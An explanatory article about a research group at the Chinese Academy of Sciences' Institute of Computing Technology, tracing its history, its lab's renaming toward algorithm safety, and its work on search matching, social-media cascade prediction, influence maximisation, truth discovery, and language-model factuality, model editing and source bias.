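# The CAS Key Laboratory of Network Data Science and Technology and Cheng Xueqi's group

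## The laboratory, its people and its names

A group of computer scientists in Beijing, directed by Cheng Xueqi, worked on web search, social networks and large-scale data mining as the CAS Key Laboratory of Network Data Science and Technology. The laboratory belongs to the Institute of Computing Technology (ICT) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS). More recently, members of the group have studied large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and when people can rely on them. ICT now lists some of its researchers under a laboratory with a different name, for the safety of intelligent algorithms. Whether the newer work grew out of the older depends partly on who did each and in which laboratory.

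### The institute

The academy founded ICT in 1956 as China's first institution for computer research. In 1958 the institute built the 103, the country's first general-purpose electronic digital computer. In 1964 it built the 119, a large Chinese-designed computer that contributed to China's first nuclear test. By 1972 ICT had about 1,000 employees and ten laboratories. Several technology companies began there, including the computer maker Lenovo and the chip designers Loongson and Cambricon.

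Today ICT does research on processors, computer systems, networks, data science and artificial intelligence. It also runs the computer science school of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, so its senior researchers are often professors there too. The institute has trained more than 6,000 graduates since 1960. Some stayed, including Shen Huawei, one of Cheng's closest collaborators, who went from doctoral student to full researcher at the institute.

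A CAS key laboratory is a research unit recognised by the academy and hosted by one of its institutes. A national key laboratory (全国重点实验室, often translated as "State Key Laboratory") is recognised by the Chinese state. ICT's processor laboratory has national status, while its Network Data Science laboratory had CAS status. An ICT researcher can belong to both a laboratory and one of the institute's research centres, so a laboratory's members may come from several of the institute's other units.

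### Cheng Xueqi and his colleagues

The laboratory existed by 2018, when ISC High Performance, an international supercomputing conference, described Cheng in a biography as the laboratory's director and as a full professor and vice director of ICT. He had received his doctorate from the academy in 2006, and he worked mainly on web search and data mining, data science, and social media analysis. He also held posts in China's professional societies, as general secretary of the China Computer Federation's task force on big data and vice-chair of a task force on Chinese information retrieval, the field that builds search engines. In 2015 he was a general co-chair of WSDM, an international conference on web search and data mining.

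The group is older than the first firm date for the laboratory. In 2006, twelve years before the ISC biography, Cheng and Shen were both on an ICT team at the Text REtrieval Conference, an annual event where research groups test search systems on shared collections of documents. The team's task was to find experts on a given topic, and the title of its paper refers to the "social network structure behind the mailing lists". This small project combined search and social networks, the two lines of research that later made up most of the group's output.

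Shen, who signs his English papers Huawei Shen or Hua-Wei Shen, is the group's specialist in networks. According to the Institute of Computing Technology, he was a doctoral student there from 2004 to January 2010. He became an assistant researcher that March, an associate researcher in 2012 and a full researcher, a rank equivalent to professor, in October 2017. His early papers are about communities, meaning sets of people or pages with many links among themselves and few to the outside, and his later ones are about how messages spread and how popular they will become. He also worked with Albert-László Barabási, one of the founders of modern network science, on how scientists divide the credit for joint papers, and he translated Barabási's books into Chinese. Cheng co-wrote more than forty of the fifty journal articles on Shen's list, so the list is largely a record of the group's work.

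Some of this research had customers outside universities. Shen, Cheng and Sun Xiaoqian looked for manipulated shares by studying the network of who trades with whom. From 2018 to 2021, Shen's projects included a platform for monitoring internet finance, with 9 million yuan from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. The foundation had granted 800,000 yuan for his 2015 to 2018 study of message popularity.

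Guo Jiafeng worked on search and was the laboratory's executive deputy director, the deputy who normally handles daily business, according to *郭嘉丰 研究员、博导 中国科学院计算技术研究所*, his University of Chinese Academy of Sciences staff profile as of April 2024. His fields are information retrieval, natural language understanding, machine learning and systems for analysing big data. By then he had published more than 100 papers and won best-paper prizes at the search and data-mining conferences CIKM in 2011 and WSDM in 2022, and a best student paper prize in 2012 at SIGIR, the main information retrieval conference. Government bodies and the internet companies Toutiao and Sogou have used results from his research. He and Shen had different specialities but wrote papers together, including two with Cheng, one on community structure in 2009 and one on suggesting search queries in 2010.

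Several other researchers recur beside Cheng and Shen:

- Cao Qi works on predicting how widely a post will spread. She was first author of a 2017 paper on DeepHawkes, a neural network for that purpose, and of a 2020 paper that applied graph neural networks, which learn from the links between items, to the same problem.
- Liu Shenghua has modelled how strongly users influence one another and has written on detecting anomalies in data. He now also supervises doctoral research on trustworthy language models.
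- Jin Xiaolong has studied how rumours spread on Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, and how to match entries for the same thing across different knowledge bases.

Liu moved from the network side of the group to language models, which is a small piece of evidence about the larger question. Others left before the change of subject. Xu Jun, who had worked at Microsoft Research Asia, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and ICT, joined Renmin University of China in September 2018, according to that university's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence.

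### From network data to algorithm safety

Guo still held his post under the old name in April 2024, and English descriptions of ICT from 2025 still included the Network Data Science laboratory. But that same year, a doctoral student of Liu Shenghua's gave the "CAS Key Laboratory of AI Security" as an affiliation. By December 2025 a similar name had appeared in Chinese on ICT's website, and by the following summer the name included the word "national". The listings of three researchers show this sequence of names.

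| Researcher | Home unit at ICT | Earlier listing | Later listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen Huawei | Research centre for cognitive intelligence systems | December 2025 and January 2026: also 智能算法安全重点实验室 (key laboratory of intelligent algorithm safety) | August 2026: also 智能算法安全全国重点实验室 (national key laboratory of intelligent algorithm safety) |
| Wang Fei | Research centre for intelligent equipment systems | February 2026: home unit only | July 2026: also the national key laboratory |
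| Ao Xiang | Key laboratory of intelligent information processing | May 2026: home unit only | August 2026: also the national key laboratory |

At the turn of the year, the Institute of Computing Technology (ICT) listed the same career dates and publications for Shen as it did in August, with no publications after 2020. Somebody therefore changed his affiliation on purpose without updating the rest of his profile. The timing is approximate, since a website can lag well behind the event it records. If ICT updated all its profiles promptly, the national laboratory would have been added to them between May and July 2026, after Ao's earlier listing and before Wang's later one. The date could be earlier if ICT was slow to update Ao's profile.

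This evidence shows only that ICT changed where it lists its researchers. The overlap in people could mean that the laboratory was renamed, but the older laboratory may equally have continued alongside the new one or contributed only some of its staff. Cheng was director of the Network Data Science laboratory in 2018, but that does not establish who directs the national one.

The national laboratory extends beyond Cheng's group. Ao belongs to the intelligent information processing laboratory, a separate unit of ICT, where he was a doctoral student from 2010 and became a full researcher in October 2025. Much of his research concerns online payment fraud and loan default risk. ICT records that he has also worked on problems that closely fit the new laboratory's name: a hidden attack on graph neural networks, a defence against such attacks in programs that generate text, and a method for training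 language models towards several goals at once. Cheng did not co-author any of the papers Ao lists from 2021 onwards. In May 2026 ICT gave the information processing laboratory as Ao's only affiliation, and he kept that affiliation when the national laboratory was listed beside it.

Wang comes from an even more distant field. His centre works on 装备, "equipment", a word that in official Chinese often refers to military hardware, and the patents that the Institute of Computing Technology lists for him include one for recognising targets from unmanned platforms. Most of his papers are about forecasting from series of measurements, such as traffic flow and air quality. Cheng has co-authored four of his papers since 2024, including a benchmark for forecasting methods and a 2026 study of how language models carry out long research tasks. In February 2026, however, the institute listed Wang only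 under the equipment centre. All three researchers kept their home units when the national laboratory appeared in their profiles, which suggests that the laboratory draws on several existing groups.

A paper that lists the national laboratory as an affiliation does not necessarily come from the people who studied search and social networks, so the authors' names are a better guide to continuity than the affiliation.

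### Safety or security

The laboratory's English names vary mostly because the Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both "safety", as in 食品安全 (food safety), and "security", as in 国家安全 (national security). English-speaking engineers usually use "safety" for protection against accidents and malfunctions, and "security" for protection against someone who means harm. A translator of 智能算法安全 has to choose one, and the choice changes what the laboratory seems to work on.

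In the rest of the phrase, 智能 means "intelligent" and 算法 means "algorithm", so a literal translation is "intelligent algorithm safety" or "intelligent algorithm security". The student's "AI Security" uses the more familiar "AI" instead, and is probably an English name for the laboratory that appeared on Shen's profile at the end of 2025. The student's stated interest was trustworthy language models, a subject that includes mistakes not caused by an attacker, though an English reader might expect a laboratory with this name to work mainly against hackers.

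Another ICT group has the same difficulty within a single text. Zhang Jie and Shan Shiguang lead a team in the institute's Visual Information Processing and Learning group (VIPL), which works mainly on images and video. The team's English description, *AI Safety and Trustworthiness Group*, has "safety" in its title, but the body refers to "intrinsic and derivative security issues of artificial intelligence". These include adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to make a model fail, and backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. English speakers would call both security problems. But the team's "security assessment" of large models also covers hallucinations (confident false statements), unfairness and values that differ from those people intended, which an English-speaking researcher would more naturally call "safety" problems.

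Zhang and Shan's team wants algorithms to be "trustworthy, manageable, and controllable", which is close to the three goals of Cheng's group, trustworthiness, regulatability and controllability. "Safety" is a better translation of the group's term 安全 than "security", because the group defines the term to include an algorithm's own failures and its effects on society as well as deliberate attacks.

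## Relevance, influence and credibility: research on search and social networks

From about 2012 to 2020, the group published research on the relevance, influence and credibility of online information. Relevance is how well a document meets the need behind a search query. Influence is the power of a user or message to make other people act, for example by reposting. Credibility is how far a claim deserves belief. *DeClarE*, a 2018 paper on checking claims automatically, uses the word "credibility" because objective truth is, in its words, "often elusive or ill-defined".

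Relevance, influence and credibility do not always go together. A page stating that Sydney is the capital of Australia is relevant to a search for Australia's capital, but it is false. A false rumour may reach millions of people while an accurate correction reaches almost nobody. A program that measures one property therefore gives little information about the other two, and the group used different methods to study each.

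### Relevance: comparing two texts word by word

TF-IDF, a traditional way to match texts, counts the words they share and gives rare words more weight. It ignores word order and treats "famous" and "popular" as unrelated. Some early neural models instead turned each text into a single list of numbers and compared the two lists, which lost the information about which word matched which. *Text Matching as Image Recognition* (Pang, Lan and colleagues, 2016) kept the word-by-word comparison. All six authors, including Guo Jiafeng, Xu Jun and Cheng Xueqi, gave the CAS key laboratory as their affiliation.

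Their model, MatchPyramid, compares every word of one text with every word of the other and puts the results in a grid. In the simplest version a cell contains 1 if the two words are identical and 0 if they are not. For the query "capital of Australia" and the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the grid is:

| | Sydney | is | the | capital | of | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
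| capital | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| of | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Australia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model then treats the grid as a picture, with each number as the brightness of a pixel, so a shared phrase appears as a diagonal line. The model finds these lines with a convolutional neural network, a type of program common in image recognition, which slides small squares of weights called kernels across the picture. For example, a kernel might have three rows and three columns, with 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. The total is 3 over the last three columns of this grid, where the shared phrase is, and 0 at the other three positions.

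In practice, the network learns the weights from pairs of texts marked as matching or not, either by people or from records. Different kernels pick up different patterns, such as the diagonal running the other way when "noodles and dumplings" is compared with "dumplings and noodles". A second layer combines these patterns into larger ones. Between layers, the model keeps only the largest value in each region, which also brings texts of different lengths to the same size. A small final network turns the remaining values into a score.

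Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" would leave every number in the grid unchanged. The true sentence and the false one would get the same score.

Pang and colleagues also filled the grid in two ways that allow for similar words, both of which represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers. One takes the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the other takes their dot product, which also depends on the vectors' lengths. On a standard test of whether two sentences mean the same, with 4,076 training pairs and 1,725 test pairs, the dot-product version was right 75.9% of the time. TF-IDF scored 70.3%, and answering "yes" every time would have scored 66.5%. An older model did slightly better, at 76.8%, but it relied on training with a large outside collection of parsed sentences.

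The second test, on 838,908 pairs of texts, was to tell from the openings of two abstracts whether one paper cited the other. The dot-product version scored 88.7% and TF-IDF 82.6%, while the version that recognised only identical words fell to 73.8%. Scientists often describe the same thing in different words, so exact matching misses many connections between papers. The learned vectors also help to explain the dot product's advantage. The vector for "the" had a length of 0.448, and the one for "rfid", a radio tagging technology, had a length of 1.878. The dot product therefore gave technical terms more weight, although no one had labelled them as technical.

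Neither test involved a search engine. *A Study of MatchPyramid Models on Ad-hoc Retrieval* (2016) applied the model to ranking documents for a query and added a fourth measure of word similarity. In its next model, *DeepRank* (2017), the group followed three steps that it attributed to human judges: find the relevant places in a document, judge each one, and combine the judgements. The steps do not include checking the facts. That is reasonable for a search engine whose users can compare several results, but it matters more in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model uses the retrieved documents to write an answer.

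### Influence: predicting how far a message will spread

An information cascade is the chain of reposts by which a message spreads on a social network. The group mostly studied cascades on Sina Weibo, and usually tried to predict a cascade's later size from its first hours.

One approach is to predict a post's popularity from measurable features of its early reposts. The group tested two such features in *Popularity Prediction in Microblogging Network* (2013), using 16.6 million posts from July 2011. Adding the density of links among the early reposters cut the prediction error from 0.77 to 0.63, and adding the depth of the repost chain cut it to 0.61. Posts spread further when the early reposters had few links to one another and the chains were long. Both are signs that a post has already spread beyond the original circle of friends.

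The other approach is to write down a random process that could have produced the reposts, then fit it to the data. Bao, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling and Predicting Popularity Dynamics of Microblogs using Self-Excited Hawkes Processes*, used a process in which every event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Their formula for the rate of reposting at time *t* is:

λ(t) = v·e^(−βt) + α·Σ e^(−β(t − tⱼ))

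The first term is the original post's contribution to the repost rate. It starts at *v* and fades at a speed set by β. The sum covers all reposts so far, made at times *tⱼ*. Each raises the rate by α when it appears, and this increase fades at the same speed. Suppose *v* = 2, α = 0.5 and β = 1, with time in hours and reposts after 1 hour and 1.5 hours. At 2 hours the original post contributes 0.27, the older repost 0.18 and the newer one 0.30, for a rate of about 0.76 reposts an hour. Each repost directly causes α/β others on average, here one half, so this cascade will die out.

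An earlier model by Shen, Barabási and others treated all previous reposts as a single stimulus. Bao and colleagues compared it with the new model on 5,670 Weibo posts, fitting each model to the first six hours and predicting the next 42. The new model had lower errors throughout and more often came within 20% of the true count. But they included only posts with more than ten reposts in the first hour and more than 100 within two days. The comparison therefore shows how well the models track posts that have already taken off, but not whether they can distinguish them from the great majority that never do.

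#### DeepHawkes

Two years later, Cao, Shen and colleagues (2017) tried to join the two approaches in *DeepHawkes*. They kept the structure of the self-exciting process and used a neural network to learn its parts. According to *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020), the new model has counterparts to three elements of the older process: the influence of each user, how reposts excite further reposts, and how the effect fades over time.

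DeepHawkes first breaks a cascade into paths. If Li reposts Wang's message and Zhao then reposts it from Li, Zhao's path is Wang, Li, Zhao. Each user has a learned vector. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, turns each path into a single vector *hⱼ*, *T3MAL* (2025) notes in its description of the model, and the model adds these vectors together. With the weighting for time, the sum can be written as:

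c = Σ w(T − tⱼ)·hⱼ

Here *T* is the end of the observation period and *w* is a weight for the age of the repost. A final network converts *c* into a forecast. The 2015 formula gave every repost the same boost α, which had to fade along a fixed curve. In DeepHawkes the contribution depends on who passed the message to whom, and the data determine how quickly it fades. DeepHawkes is somewhat harder to interpret, because the individual numbers in *hⱼ* have no plain meaning, whereas α is the strength of a repost.

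The Weibo data that Cao and colleagues released with their code contain 119,313 messages posted on 1 June 2016, each with its reposts over 24 hours and the full path of every repost. They also tested their model, DeepHawkes, on citations of scientific papers, and reported that it predicted better than feature-based and generative methods. But later comparisons were mixed, and *CasSeqGCN* (2021) found that DeepHawkes sometimes did worse than models with hand-chosen features.

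A more general problem is that researchers across the field usually divided cascades at random into a training set and a test set. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Leakage to Fidelity*, pointed out that a model can then train on cascades from the same period as those it has to predict, with many of the same users and bursts of activity, which a forecaster working in real time could not do. They illustrated the problem with 1,000 artificial cascades in two scenarios. With a random split, a simple neural network had lower errors than DeepHawkes in one scenario. With a split by time, DeepHawkes had clearly lower errors than the simple network in both (1.66 against 2.91, and 2.25 against 2.99), while some newer, more complicated models had higher errors than DeepHawkes.

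DeepHawkes performed well in that small test. However, its original Weibo data all come from one day, so no split of them can test how the model would perform a month later. Researchers still use DeepHawkes for comparison, most recently in *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026).

DeepHawkes works only from people who have already reposted a message. In *Popularity Prediction on Social Platforms with Coupled Graph Neural Networks*, Cao, Shen and colleagues (2019) also modelled the people who might repost it next, using Weibo's record of who follows whom. One network estimates how likely each user is to repost the message, given the users they follow. A second estimates how influence passes along the links, and each network uses the other's output. Each additional layer extends the effect one step further through the follower network. The predicted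 popularity is the sum of all the users' probabilities. In the paper's experiments, the model made better predictions than earlier methods on artificial and Weibo data.

#### StaticGreedy and the cost of scale

A company planning an advertising campaign may want to know which users to recruit so that its message spreads furthest. *StaticGreedy* (Cheng Suqi, Shen and colleagues, 2012) studied this problem, known as influence maximisation, in a simple model of spreading. Each user who receives the message has one chance to pass it to each neighbour, with a given probability. The aim is to choose a fixed number of starting users, or "seeds", who will reach the most people on average.

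Trying every combination is impossible on a large network. The usual shortcut is a greedy algorithm, which picks the user with the largest reach, then the user who adds most to the first, and so on. This comes with a guarantee of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reach, provided that returns diminish. In symbols, if the seed set *S* is part of a larger set *T*, then for any new user *v*:

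I(S ∪ {v}) − I(S) ≥ I(T ∪ {v}) − I(T)

where *I* is the expected number of people reached. In other words, a new seed can never add more to a large set than to a smaller one inside it, since the large set has already reached some of the same people.

The true value of *I* obeys this rule, but programs cannot calculate it exactly on networks of ordinary size, so they simulate the spread many times and take the average. Earlier algorithms ran new simulations for every round of choices, and Cheng Suqi and colleagues showed how this breaks the rule. In their example, each link works with a probability of one half. In the first round's simulation, user 4 reaches nobody else and so adds 1. In the next round, after the algorithm has picked user 2, different links happen to work and user 4 adds 3. User 4 now seems more valuable than before, purely by chance. Earlier programs had suppressed this noise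 by running 10,000 or 20,000 simulations in every round.

StaticGreedy tosses all the coins once, at the start. Each set of tosses produces a snapshot of the network containing only the links that would work, and the algorithm uses the same 100 snapshots in every round. Because the people a seed can reach within a snapshot never change, the number of new people a candidate would add can fall but never rise as the algorithm adds seeds. The same is true of the average over all the snapshots, so diminishing returns hold exactly, even though the estimate of reach is still rough. This does little harm, because an error that swaps the third and fourth seeds leaves the same people in the set.

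The experiments covered six networks, the largest with 655,000 people and another with 22 million links. The standard greedy program could finish only on the two smallest, where it took hours. StaticGreedy took seconds on those two, and its reach was less than 2% smaller. A further improvement made StaticGreedy two to seven times faster. The researchers did not know how to work out in advance how many snapshots a network needs. Under one way of setting the probabilities, choosing the users with the most links did about as well on some networks. The probabilities were assumptions, such as 1% for every link, so the experiments show that the algorithm solves the mathematical problem quickly but do not show whether real users would pass on an advertisement as the model predicts.

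### Credibility: conflicting sources and rumours

Truth discovery estimates which conflicting claims are true and which sources are reliable, each from the other. Suppose that three websites list the years in which three bridges opened:

| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bridge | 1931 | 1931 | 1913 |
| Second bridge | 1958 | 1958 | 1985 |
| Third bridge | 1932 | no entry | 1923 |

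A majority vote settles the first two bridges but ties on the third. A truth discovery program starts by giving the sites equal weight and provisionally accepts 1931 and 1958. It then scores the sites against those answers, which A matches both times and C contradicts both times. When it returns to the third bridge, it gives A's claim more weight and chooses 1932. It repeats the two steps until the answers and scores stop changing.

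The procedure assumes that the sites made their mistakes independently. If A and B had both copied 1931 and 1958 from the same faulty list, the program would reward them for agreeing and mark down C, the only site that was right.

The group's contribution was a four-page paper by Lyu, Ouyang and colleagues (2017), *Truth Discovery by Claim and Source Embedding*. They objected that methods like the one above rely on hand-written rules for how trust passes between sources and claims, which are arbitrary and hard to adapt. Statistical methods avoid the rules but allow for only a few hidden causes of error. Lyu and colleagues instead gave each source and claim an embedding, a learned list of numbers like the word vectors in MatchPyramid. This changes how a program represents trust, but the program still has only a record of who claimed what and no outside evidence of which source is right.

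This kind of work suits facts that fit in a table, but a rumour on Weibo is usually a sentence or a story, often with no competing version to compare it with. In another 2017 study, Liu Yahui, Jin Xiaolong, Shen and Cheng Xueqi asked whether rumours spread differently from other messages. They measured new features of how messages spread on Weibo, compared rumours with non-rumours, and trained programs to tell them apart. The features proved useful in comparisons with existing methods.

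Here the group used its work on influence to judge credibility. But how a message spreads is only indirect evidence of its credibility. An accurate report of a disaster might spread in the same way as a false one, and the pattern becomes visible only after many people have seen the message. Liu, Jin and Shen addressed this delay in a 2019 paper on identifying rumours early, which the Institute of Computing Technology lists among Shen's publications.

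### Uses in finance, marketing and the monitoring of opinion

The clearest practical use of the network research is in finance. People who secretly work together can trade shares among themselves to create a false impression of demand, and may then appear in the network of trades as a clique, a set in which everyone has traded with everyone else. Shen, Cheng Xueqi and Sun Xiaoqian continued their work on manipulated shares in a 2019 paper with Shi Fabin, which used cliques to look for collusion. The 9-million-yuan platform for monitoring internet finance was to include a "demonstration application" (示范应用), according to the Institute of Computing Technology. The grant shows that the state paid for a practical system, but not how many frauds it caught.

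StaticGreedy's stated purpose was marketing. The 2019 paper on the popularity model had a co-author at WeChat, Tencent's messaging service, which suggests commercial interest in the forecasts. However, the experiments used Weibo data, so they are not evidence that WeChat adopted the model.

In 2015, Bao and colleagues named "public opinion monitoring", alongside viral marketing, as a field in which popularity prediction matters. They mentioned it as a possible application but tested only the accuracy of their forecasts. Their model needs only the times of the reposts, so an official could use it equally well to find a dangerous rumour before it spread or an accurate but unwelcome report.

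## Factual reliability: experiments on language models

Suppose a language model learned in training that a museum closes at six, but the museum now closes at five. The model is factually right if it answers "five". It follows the supplied text if it answers from a leaflet it is given, whether or not the leaflet is correct. It accepts a correction if it answers "five" without a leaflet after someone changes the closing time stored in the model. A model can do one of these and fail at the others, so researchers need to test each separately.

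In practice, the text given to a model is often a document found by a search system, as in retrieval-augmented generation. According to *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), Lewis and colleagues introduced this method in 2020. The method depends on context-faithfulness, which is how closely a model follows the text it is given when that text conflicts with what it learned in training.

Cheng Xueqi's group has studied both the search and how the model uses the results. By 2024 the group's papers listed the affiliation "CAS Key Laboratory of AI Safety", and papers first posted in 2025 list "State Key Laboratory of AI Safety", so the researchers seem to have used the national name before ICT added it to their staff pages in 2026.

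### Being right and following the text

*Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether methods that make a model more accurate from memory also make it worse at following a document. The methods change how a trained model produces its answers without training it again. DoLa and ICD adjust the probability of each possible next word, DoLa by comparing different layers of the model and ICD by comparing the model with a version made to produce false statements. ITI and TruthX instead shift the numbers inside the model as it runs, in a direction associated with true statements.

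Bi and colleagues applied these methods to Llama 2, an open model from 2023. They measured factual accuracy with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and with FActScore, which splits a biography into individual claims and checks each one. They measured context-faithfulness with MQuAKE, whose questions come with statements that contradict what the model learned.

One question concerns the wrestling programme WWE Velocity. It asks for the official language of the country where the creator's spouse is a citizen. From memory, a model can reason that Vince McMahon created the programme, that his wife Linda is a US citizen, and that the answer is English. But the supplied text states that Stan Lee created the programme and that the official language of the US is German. A model that follows the text reasons that Lee's wife Joan is a US citizen and answers "German".

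The test therefore counts a false answer as correct and a true one as a mistake. This is deliberate, because the same conflict arises when the document is right and the model's memory is outdated. In this example, however, the final answer is an incomplete check, because both wives are American. A model could pass by using the statement about German without the one about Stan Lee.

The results for the smaller Llama 2 model, with ten worked examples in each MQuAKE prompt, were:

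| Method | TruthfulQA, single best answer | FActScore | MQuAKE, answers that follow the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 63.8% | 81.3% |
| DoLa | 32.9% | 61.3% | 66.5% |
| ICD | 46.3% | 66.3% | 64.9% |
| ITI | 37.0% | 62.4% | 67.5% |
| TruthX | 54.2% | 65.3% | 32.7% |

TruthX improved the TruthfulQA score most and reduced context-faithfulness most. DoLa and ITI also reduced context-faithfulness, but they did not improve either measure of accuracy in the table, though DoLa did help under a more lenient way of scoring TruthfulQA. Greater accuracy therefore cannot be the only reason context-faithfulness fell.

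The biggest fall was with TruthX when the model wrote out its reasoning. Its score dropped from 82.5% to 26.5%, a relative fall of 67.9%. The paper's abstract gives the largest fall as 69.7%, and some of the declines in its results are relative percentages while others are percentage points, so the scores are a safer guide.

Bi and colleagues looked at the first word that distinguished the supplied answer from the remembered one, such as "States" or "Kingdom" after "United", to find out why the models ignored the text. Every method made the supplied word less likely and the remembered word more likely. This supports their explanation that the methods make a model rely too much on its memory. However, they also counted answers in the wrong format as unfaithful, so part of the fall in faithfulness may have occurred because the methods made the model worse at following instructions in general.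 They tested two sizes of one model family, both far weaker than the models people use now.

Later work casts doubt on some of the gains in accuracy. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) replicated five methods that, unlike those above, retrain the model. They tested all five on the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same four sets of questions. Apart from two results on long answers, no method was significantly better than the original model. One method rewarded any claim supported by evidence, and 36% of the biographies it produced contained claims unrelated to the request. A model can thus raise its factuality score by adding true but irrelevant statements.

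The conflict between accuracy and context-faithfulness has also appeared in a newer kind of training, in which a small model writes answers and a larger one guides it word by word. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues at Yale (2026) asked a small Qwen3 model questions about scientific papers. They then changed one fact in each paper, along with every mention that depended on it, and asked again. Training raised accuracy on the original papers from 49.0% to 52.4% but lowered it on the altered ones from 44.5% to 39.2%. Among the questions the model had answered correctly from the original paper, the share on which it kept the old answer for the altered paper rose from 20.1% to 35.8%.

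But the Yale researchers also found a way to make the small model both more accurate and more likely to follow its documents. When they showed the larger model the passage containing the answer, the small model reached 60.6% on the original papers and 52.6% on the altered ones. Somebody has to mark those passages in the training data, which takes time.

Cheng and Liu Shenghua, who had modelled influence between users in the group's earlier work, also co-wrote Bi and colleagues' study. Its problem resembles truth discovery, since the model's memory and the document are two sources that disagree. But truth discovery estimates which source is more reliable, whereas this test always treats the document as the right one to follow. Bi and colleagues place the study among research on hallucination and knowledge conflicts in language models, and take their methods and test questions from that research.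 The study is stronger evidence that the group followed the field's turn to language models than that it continued its own research on credibility.

### Correcting a stored fact

Model editing changes a particular fact stored in a trained model without retraining the whole model. A developer might use it to update the name of the president after an election. Researchers had reported that it worked about 96% of the time, but Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) suspected in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that the tests were too easy.

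They assembled 19,249 questions from three public collections and used only those that a model had at first answered wrongly. After editing, Llama 2 7B gave the correct answer 38.5% of the time, averaged over six editing methods. The new questions were not the main cause of the fall. Under the old test conditions, the methods scored about 96% on these questions too, across the three models in the study. The earlier tests had four features that inflated the scores:

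- **Identical wording.** The test used the same bare question as the edit, without the instructions that normally surround a question in use.
- **Teacher forcing.** The test supplied the correct earlier words at every step. Suppose the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with "Pablo". The test replaces this with "Horacio" before the model chooses its next word, so it may still get "Coppola" right.
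- **Partial credit.** The score was the share of matching words or parts of words, so a wrong name could earn points if half of it was right.
- **A fixed length.** The test cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. One edited model answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". The old test saw only the first part.

Yang and colleagues measured these effects on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 questions. Their results form a sequence in which each row below keeps the changes from the rows above:

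| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instructions added to the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| No partial credit | 75.1% | 78.3% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

FT-M trains a small part of the model on the new fact, and ROME locates where the model stores the old fact and rewrites it. WISE and GRACE put the new fact in an added memory. GRACE scored almost perfectly on the old test and failed completely on the realistic one. Much of ROME's drop came in the last step, when the model often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. A user would still find such an answer unreliable, but the model had not necessarily failed to store the correction.

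The methods did even worse when the researchers made 1,000 corrections one after another. The average success rate fell to about 9%. FT-M reached 40.5%, but it damaged the models' other knowledge. The models then scored between 0.4% and 20.4% on unrelated questions.

Part of this failure was avoidable. In a follow-up, *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) noticed that researchers using FT-M had trained the model on one correction until it learned it, then moved on to the next, so later corrections overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary training goes through the whole set several times. Switching to this method, with no other change, raised success on 1,000 corrections from 75.3% to 99.7% for Llama 3 8B, and from 41.1% to 100% for Mistral 7B.

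The group then chose more carefully which part of the model to train and made each update from several corrections at once. In its largest test, the group made 100,000 corrections to a model with 72 billion parameters. The model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, and its average score on general tests fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. These figures come from the stricter kind of test used in the earlier paper. They overturn that paper's finding that editing breaks down after 1,000 corrections, but not its criticism of the old tests.

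The same model gave the new answer to only 57.6% of rephrased questions, so a user who words a question differently may well get the old fact. The method also solves a slightly easier problem than making corrections one at a time, because the developer keeps the earlier corrections and trains on them again when new ones arrive.

Shen Huawei, Cao Qi and Cheng co-authored both editing papers. Shen and Cao had worked together on DeepHawkes, but nothing in the editing papers derives from it. Both the problem and the editing methods are new to the group. The methods and most of the test data come from other language-model researchers.

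### Source bias in search results

A model that follows its documents faithfully is only as reliable as those documents. AI systems now generate many web pages and images, and search models may rank these above human-made content of similar relevance, a tendency called source bias. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) credits Dai and colleagues with discovering this bias in text search.

In *Invisible Relevance Bias*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect in image search. For each photograph in two standard collections, they had a language model merge its five captions into one description. An image generator then made several pictures from the description, and they kept the one most similar to the photograph. Five people compared the pairs from one collection, Flickr30k, and judged the photograph more relevant to the caption in 46% of cases, the generated picture more relevant in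 14%, and the two equally relevant in the rest. Relevance would therefore not justify a search model ranking the generated pictures first.

Most of the six search models preferred the generated pictures, but by very different margins. On Flickr30k, FLAVA put the matching photograph first for 8.9% of captions and the matching generated picture first for 61.3%. For VSE, the figures were 26.4% and 32.0%. For BEIT-3, both were 39.8%.

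The researchers also replaced some of VSE's training photographs with generated pictures, and its bias grew as they replaced more. They warned of a vicious circle in which search engines show more generated pictures, more of these end up in training data, and the next search models favour them even more. Their experiment supports the claim that generated pictures in training data increase bias, but it does not measure how often search results enter later training sets.

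The researchers reversed the preference by penalising VSE during training whenever it scored a generated picture above the matching photograph. Applying the penalty to half of these cases made the rankings nearly even, and applying it to all of them put photographs far ahead. The researchers then compared the model's vectors for generated pictures before and after this training, and found that the vectors of very different pictures had shifted in a similar way. When they added the opposite of this shift to the vectors of real photographs, the original model ranked the photographs above the generated pictures. This indicated that generated pictures share a feature, invisible to people, that raises their scores.

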